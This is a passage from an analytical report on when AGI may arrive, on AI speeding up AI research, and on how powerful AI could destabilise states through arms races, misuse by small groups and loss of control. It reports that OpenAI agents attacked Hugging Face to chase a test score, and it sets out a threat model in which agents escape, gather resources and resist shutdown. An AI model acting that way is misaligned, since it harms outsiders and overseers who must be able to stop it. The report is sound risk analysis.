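METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. The people whose times set the human baseline had no prior context for each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scored it.

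Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google now show how large the gap is. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives figures for lower success rates. In March agents completed 23 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

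On OpenAI's own work, an agent in October had a roughly even chance of completing a task of two or three hours, while METR's tests had given a model released in February a time horizon of twelve hours. Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's data also suggest rapid growth. The October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Some of the gain may not be real, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

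The success rate also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. In November METR released a new round of tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers have made their biggest gains in coding and mathematics by rewarding a model when a computer confirms its answer, which is harder to do for the choice of a research direction.

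*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed study of that weakness. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

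The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. At first the agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing and presented that as a result. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent.

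Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The models are no longer the best available, so the result is most useful as a description of what AI lacked in mid-2026. AGI as this report defines it would need those missing abilities, since deciding which problem to work on and when to give up is a large part of cognitive work.

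### How much AI speeds up AI research

Agents that cannot run a project alone can still speed up the people who run it. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to measure this effect. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed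 roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

Anthropic's own earlier estimates of the speedup were lower, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

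Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster. METR also pointed out weaknesses in the unredacted evidence. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

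In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had been just as sceptical of an earlier staff survey, objecting to its sample size and the framing of its questions. A randomised trial would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found that its own trials had become unreliable. Models from early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down and later ones seemed to speed them up, but some programmers now refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

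OpenAI's figures point to a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate was therefore 17 per cent higher, not double. The comparison is loose, because METR measured Anthropic against its own past rather than against the whole frontier. Still, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, so heavy use alone does not produce a doubling.

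OpenAI's researchers also credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind their recent models. The exceptions came from staff working on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One staff member had an idea that worked well only after the company's coding agent suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

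AI can speed up one part of the work a lot while speeding up the whole only a little. If it makes half of a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code, but the company now has to wait for people to review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

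### Whether the acceleration would feed on itself

Suppose that METR is right about Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must then be far larger than a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. AI capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. Had they supplied half of the old growth, they would now have to arrive three times as fast. Had they supplied two thirds, the figure would be two and a half.
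2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model in which the two count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

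Cotra calculates that if ten times is right and the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She finds it striking that the staff polls gave a similar number, but those polls are too weak to confirm anything. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting from 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, instead of 2, the first two steps give a labour gain of between two and three times, and Anthropic could have got some of that from sources other than AI.

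How far AI can speed up its own improvement depends on the strength of the feedback. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the later gains together only match the first and the process dies out, but if each leads to one at least as large, the process continues. Cunningham and colleagues modelled this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of the nine authors summarised in a July note for METR (2026). They are least certain about how much a more capable model raises the rate at which people find better methods. The process could stall for lack of data, compute or experiments, or because AI gets good at research without getting better at much else. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

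Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the Anthropic study a strong reason to expect the full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. If the study is right, AI has already increased researchers' effective labour enough to double the pace of progress. That refutes the strictest view, that a shortage of compute would prevent any such gain, but compute could still become the limit a little later.

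Economists and philosophers disagree about how extreme the process could become. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds an economic channel, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises how long each round of the loop takes. If the first round took six months and every later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. But each new model has to be trained and tested, and if a round always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year. That would rule out growth that reaches infinity by a particular date, but growth could still be faster than exponential, and twelve large improvements in a year might be more than any government could follow.

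### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters became more alarmed after the METR study, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) documents. Their forecasts mostly describe different events, though they look like competing answers to the same question.

| Who | What would happen | When | Status or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | A disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of the government | Six months | A "reasonable chance", in his personal view |
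| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year | A naive extrapolation that assumes the gains compound |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 | What he now expects |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI takes over the building of better AI | By 2028 | 60 per cent |
| OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (2026) | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | A company target |

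None of these is a forecast of AGI as this report defines it. Clark's prediction could come true even if AI remained poor at teaching or running a business. OpenAI's target leaves people in charge and would be compatible with much of the normal-technology view. "Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings, according to the METR note on Cunningham and colleagues. Some people apply the term as soon as AI contributes anything to its own development, which has already happened, and others only when AI can develop itself without human help. According to Mother Jones, most people in the small community that worries about extinction still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

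Two people who agree on every measurement and trend could still date AGI several years apart if one requires AI to be strong in most cognitive work and the other in all of it. METR has found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI can handle tasks a thousand times longer in its best field than in its worst, which is a difference of about ten doublings. If horizons double every four months in every field, the worst field will reach today's best level in a little over three years, and if they double every seven months, it will take nearly six. The delay may be longer, since fields without automatic ways to check answers may improve more slowly.

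Definitions of AGI that require physical abilities put its arrival even later. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Language models could transform most office work and still fail both tests. Minsky's prediction is also a reason to be wary of confident experts, although he had nothing like METR's data to go on.

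This leaves a wide range of plausible dates, though distant ones are harder to defend. Dismissing AGI for the next decade means expecting the trends to slow sharply or judgement to prove far harder to automate than code. Either could happen, and the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues give some support to the second. A forecast of AGI in 2027 relies on a heavily redacted estimate from a single company and assumes that its gains compound. The evidence of 2026 is enough to support the weaker claim that matters for policy, which is that AGI could plausibly arrive within the time it takes to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it.

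### Whether policy needs a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to try to date AGI's arrival. In "AGI is not a milestone", published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argue that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. They say that if a company announced it had built AGI, by whatever definition, the announcement would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), again mainly because diffusion is slow.

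The first part of this is persuasive, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI illustrates it. Under a 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI*, by the newsletter writer natlikethat. Lawyers can work with a date much more easily than with a word that the two sides may define differently when billions of dollars depend on it.

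But the argument from diffusion is weaker where a company uses its own models to build better ones, for the reasons given in the last section. And a level of capability can call for a response even if no sharp line separates it from the levels below. Blood alcohol has no natural threshold either, but legislators set a limit because the police needed one.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a narrower threshold than AGI. The company commits to recognising "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the twofold threshold, so eleven weeks of unusually good access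 did not settle the matter. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A government that waited for everyone to agree that a company had built AGI might therefore act late, even if it had defined AGI well. It would do better to track measures that don't require agreement on what AGI is, such as the growth rate of capabilities, the share of tasks that agents finish alone, and how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. OpenAI wants the law to require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of self-improvement.

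### Hype and distraction

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, and others object that talk of AGI serves the companies that sell AI and draws attention away from the harm those companies already do. The first point is a fair warning about motives. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products double the speed of its research. Even the call by Anthropic's chief executive in September for an industry-wide slowdown could suit a leading company, if rivals had to slow down too.

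A company can profit from a true claim, though, and the evidence doesn't look like coordinated hype. OpenAI has the same commercial motive as Anthropic but reported a much smaller effect. It also published its agents' low success rates on several kinds of work and quoted staff who complained about the poor quality of what agents wrote.

It is harder to judge how independent the warnings are. METR takes no money from the AI laboratories, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the study's authors a job during the project, which the author declined. METR has since tightened its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Cotra and Christiano, whose warnings were among the most prominent in November, are married to each other. Several warnings from people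 this closely connected are weaker evidence than the same number from strangers. Some warnings come from outside this group. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that the time to prepare is now. But much of the new evidence on acceleration comes from inside a few companies, so outsiders are often reacting to the same few reports. The remedy is for companies to release more data, which Cotra and her critics both want.

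The second half of the objection is that worrying about existential risks from AI makes people less concerned about its current harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments published in 2025. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, participants who had read about existential risks became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI.

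Institutions may behave differently from individuals, because regulators have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI overlook documented social and environmental harms. A survey of individuals cannot refute that claim. Testing it would require tracing what happened to funding, staff and enforcement after officials turned to advanced AI.

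Some problems are also both present harms and examples of what people fear from AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The attack harmed a business, and the agents were pursuing a high score on a test against the wishes of the people who built them. Those who worry about AGI expect more capable systems to do the same. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and the growth sped up markedly after July.

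## How very powerful AI could destabilise states

AGI may arrive before governments can pass a law and build an agency to enforce it, so officials need to know how it might upset the political order. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of the policy institute RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. Mitre named five dangers: a decisive "wonder weapon", a wider shift in the balance of power, non-experts able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting independently in world affairs, and instability caused by the race to build AGI.

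The wonder weapon, the shift in power and the race all concern rivalry between states. The other two dangers come from small groups and from AI systems that nobody controls. Each of these five dangers requires several things to go wrong in turn, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step, and the least certain step deserves the closest look. For example, if a sequence has four steps and each is 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24 per cent.

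Assuming that AI can do whatever the story requires makes any of these sequences look inevitable. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI could do everything that physics allows, no policy would protect anyone. Fearon prefers to start with what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general had chosen it by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information.

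### Rivalry between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), contains the best-known account of how AI could lead to war between great powers. With the later defence of it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), the argument has four steps:

1. One state's developers hand AI research over to AI systems and pull far ahead of every rival.
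2. Their lead gives the state weapons or defences that can defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
3. Rivals see this coming and can't rely on a promise that the state will use its AI peacefully.
4. They attack the leading project before it succeeds, or try to catch up by taking risks with safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another by threatening to attack AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, escalating from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are easy targets because the data centres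 are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The weakest step is the claim that a lead in AI would defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He argues that the stronger side usually won wars between great powers before 1945, but he compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. A country that became vastly richer through AI would still face the risk of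 nuclear war.

To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at the same time, and the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions. If the attack needed a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. Planners could improve those odds by adding backups, but Fearon argues that they could not know the true figure, and the defender could keep changing it with decoys. A rival could also get around missile defence, because nuclear weapons don't have to travel by missile. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

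Fearon also applies the argument about slow diffusion to armies. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it. Mitre similarly notes that adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This delay gives rivals some time to respond, though less if AI can also run the factories.

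These arguments are persuasive about invading a nuclear power, but most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a non-nuclear neighbour, or disputed land that a nuclear power would not risk destruction to keep. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also does not know whether one side could use AI to find every intrusion in its own military networks while disabling its opponent's networks. If it could, its conventional forces would have a large temporary advantage, which might matter in a conflict over Taiwan.

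#### When belief is enough

A mistaken belief that AI gives a decisive advantage can lead a state to start a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. When an American president tells the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, he gives other governments a reason to act on that expectation. Fearon's case for calm would therefore help most if officials in both Washington and Beijing believed it.

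Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely, even if a leader believed AI had improved the odds of success. Few political aims would be worth the risk, and nobody could test the plan. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Such a crisis could begin with sabotage of an AI project, which leaders might attempt more readily because it is a much smaller step than a nuclear attack.

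Critics doubt that MAIM would make such a crisis less likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than American models. An intelligence service could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. A government that fears a rival will make such a mistake and attack has a reason to attack first. Spies can also steal what they find, so the monitoring that MAIM needs could speed up the race.

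Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence even without MAIM, which at least encourages states to talk, inspect each other's data centres and explain what would provoke them. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but a doctrine of sabotaging threatening projects also makes it easier for governments to sabotage a project because of faulty intelligence.

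Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state whose rivals destroy it, so the threat may not change anyone's mind. A simple model shows the problem. Let *L* be the cost of losing the programme, *V* the gain from winning the race and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. Giving up costs *L* for certain. Racing costs *L* with probability *s* and brings *V* the rest of the time, so it is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work. For the threat to deter, successful sabotage has to bring some further cost *C*, large enough that

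sC > (1 − s)(V + L)

If sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* must be more than a ninth of the sum of *V* and *L*, which is a large amount when both sides describe the prize as world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. A rival that refused every demand for openness would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Those steps presumably include war, which would make *C* large. MAIM would then deter states by threatening the kind of conflict it is supposed to prevent. Nuclear deterrence works in the same way, but everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas rivals may disagree about whether a company has begun to automate AI research, or how much of it has been automated.

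Hendrycks and Khoja want fully autonomous AI research to be one of the activities that justify sabotage. David Abecassis objects that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic suggests another difficulty, since AI was already speeding up research that people still directed. States looking for the moment when research became fully autonomous might instead find a long period in which people contributed less and less.

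Experts also disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps, in the collection she wrote with Miles Brundage and others, expects most of the danger in the period before AGI, when rivals have to guess at each other's abilities. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors who think the winner will dominate the world have little reason to share what they know.

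Only the loss of nuclear deterrence seems to require AI well beyond AGI, and Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would cause it. Better targeting and intrusion into military networks require neither AGI nor superintelligence. Fearon suspects that more firepower and better surveillance would help defenders most, because attackers have to cross open ground. Widespread hacking might even discourage war slightly, if generals on both sides stopped trusting their own equipment. The race has already begun, and continues because governments believe AGI is possible.

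### Destructive power in small groups

Fearon considers it more worrying that AI could help individuals and small groups to cause mass casualties. A state that builds a biological weapon has to fear retaliation and the infection of its own people. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may fear neither, and in a world of eight billion people it would take only a few. For AI to bring about such an attack, several things have to happen:

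1. Someone who wants to cause mass harm lacks the knowledge to do it.
2. An AI model supplies the knowledge, despite any safeguards.
3. The person obtains the materials and carries out the practical work.
4. The weapon spreads or works on a large scale before anyone can stop it.

In biology, the best evidence is on the practical step, the laboratory work. AI models outperform experts on many written tests of biological knowledge, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could follow the models' advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the internet and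 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

The participants worked towards five goals that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group had produced a sample. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

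AI users did better on some of the intermediate steps. About 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further into the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis of the pooled results, the team estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

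Several details suggest why AI helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and beginners could not recognise these mistakes. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words. Over the study, people with AI became less impressed by it, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

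The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but few people in either group succeeded. As a result, the main comparison is compatible with anything from AI reducing success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

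The trial was also easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything, and worked on the tasks separately rather than as one project. Even so, five people with almost no training completed the central tasks in eight weeks with only a web browser for guidance. The need for practical skill is therefore a serious but not impassable obstacle, and part of the protection comes from control over materials and laboratories. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A small group with one such member might gain more from AI than any of these beginners did.

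Fearon adds that groups which learn to make a chemical or biological agent have usually struggled to produce and deliver it in quantity. A highly infectious agent worries him more because it would spread by itself, but experts disagree about whether anyone could design one capable of causing a pandemic. An attacker might also make one by accident, or a legitimate laboratory might have an accident. AI that made biological research easier would increase the number of laboratories where such an accident could happen.

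#### Attack and defence in software

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can both write the malicious code and run it, so the gap between knowing how to cause harm and being able to do it, which protected people in the biology trial, is much smaller. The offence-defence balance, meaning how the cost of attacking compares with the cost of defending, matters more. A technology favours defenders if each extra pound spent on protection forces attackers to spend more than a pound to overcome it. The same model can shift the balance either way, depending on who gets it first and how well they can use it.

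Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of automated bug-finding tools, which helped defenders on balance, but that result also depends on defenders using the tools first. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and the best tool finds 90 of them. If the developer runs the tool and fixes all 90 before release, an attacker with the same tool will find nothing. Each fix also protects every customer who installs it.

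This works only if the developer searches for flaws first and customers install the repair. If criminals get a better tool before the developer does, they can exploit every flaw it finds until someone notices. Even a prompt repair can help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then look for customers who haven't updated. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about the delay before customers install a repair, known as patch lag. A company can update a web browser overnight, but a power station or hospital may run old equipment that it can't easily switch off to update.

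AI can speed up finding and exploiting flaws more than it can speed up replacing old equipment. The history of bug-finding tools is therefore a good reason to expect AI to make well-maintained software safer, but a much weaker reason to expect the same for old systems in essential services. Fearon expects a leap in the ability to attack to bring a similar leap in defence, but leaves the net effect open. Even if both sides had equally good AI, defenders could still lose for some years because they started with more old equipment.

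AI is likely to help defenders less in biology than in software. A developer can search software for flaws and send every user a fix before attackers exploit them, but no one can do this for the human body. Vaccines come closest, but someone has to test them, manufacture them and persuade people to take them. A dangerous AI capability could therefore help attackers for much longer in biology than in software, where it would soon help defenders too.

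#### From mass harm to political collapse

A state can survive a terrible attack. Governments have survived wars and epidemics, and a population under attack may support its government more strongly. To upset the political order, an attack would have to disable the government, recur so often that people lost faith in its protection, frighten leaders into taking powers that they never gave back, or be blamed on the wrong country. Each of these is possible, but arguments about attacks by small groups usually cover the number of deaths and not the political effects.

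Fearon does describe one direct way small groups could weaken a state politically, which he calls mass subversion. AI could help such groups run better influence campaigns. He expects these mainly to increase division and distrust, because persuading nearly everyone of the same thing would take almost godlike powers. Distrust makes it harder for a society to act together, including on the risks of AI. Fearon acknowledges that social media had already produced much of this effect without advanced AI, so it is hard to say how much AI would add.

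None of this requires AGI. A model that was excellent at biology or hacking and poor at everything else could help an attacker just as much as a general one. The normal-technology view is therefore a weak reason to relax about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it as one. More general AI would matter mainly because it could do more of the work, such as ordering materials, correcting mistakes or controlling laboratory equipment, and so remove the obstacles that stopped most of the people in the trial. Mitre already sees advances in AI agents as one of the things reducing those obstacles.

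### Systems that exceed their authority

People can also lose control of an AI system that nobody intended to use as a weapon. Mitre describes an AGI that gets out of the computers where its developers run it, pursues aims they did not choose and resists their attempts to turn it off. For that to threaten a state, five things would have to happen:

1. A developer gives an agent a goal and access to tools or networks.
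2. The agent finds a way to pursue the goal that the developer did not authorise.
3. The controls around the agent fail to stop it.
4. The agent gains money, computers or influence and keeps them when people try to take them back.
5. It uses them in a way that weakens the government.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a high test score. The attack is the clearest public example of the early part of this sequence. It showed that agents can do real harm to an outsider without a malicious user or an instruction to attack, and that a leading developer's controls can fail. Because OpenAI understands its models far better than a typical customer does, the incident is evidence against the assumption that organisations will give AI only as much freedom as its track record justifies.

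People contained the agents at Hugging Face, as they did in the similar cases that came to light in 2026. Those cases are not evidence that the agents were seeking power. An agent that breaks into a computer to get a better test score has exceeded its authority, but it may have no use for the computer once the test ends. None of the cases showed an AI system building up its own resources and keeping them despite a determined effort to shut it down. That step is the weakest in the sequence, because agents depend on data centres that people own and can switch off, and because keeping power for months is much harder than moving through a badly guarded network for a few days.

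An agent that is only trying to get a high test score may still be a concern, because access to more computers helps with that goal and with almost any other. A more capable agent might therefore seek money or influence even if it wasn't built to, and it might resist interruption because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. This is an argument about what future systems might do. The incidents support its starting point, that agents pursuing an ordinary goal sometimes take forbidden routes to it, but they don't show how far such behaviour would go as capability grows.

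Containing an attack is also different from preventing one. The containment shows that people could regain control of the AI systems of 2026 once they knew something was wrong. Anyone who expects AI to stay at roughly that level can find this reassuring and concentrate on better security, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a later stage, when AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. A developer at that stage might not notice the problem in time to contain it, and one success in 2026 is little evidence that the developer would.

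Loss of control in this full sense probably requires AGI or something beyond it, since the system would have to outmanoeuvre people trying to stop it. Less capable systems can still cause damaging incidents, and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that these may become persistent as companies build agents into economic and technical systems. A country's benefit from AI would then depend on how much remained after the losses from accidents. Many small failures would be expensive and could reduce confidence in banks or public services, but a state can withstand steady losses like these for a long time.

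The greater political danger from a limited incident may be that a foreign government misunderstands it. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network during a test. Officials in Beijing might not believe it was an accident, particularly if they already suspected American plans to sabotage their AI projects. Covert attacks are hard to trace, as Mueller observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and a government that has carried them out before will find it harder to convince others that this intrusion was a mistake. An agent could start such a crisis without seeking power, and the systems of 2026 were already capable of the intrusion.

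## How to judge a policy when the forecast is disputed

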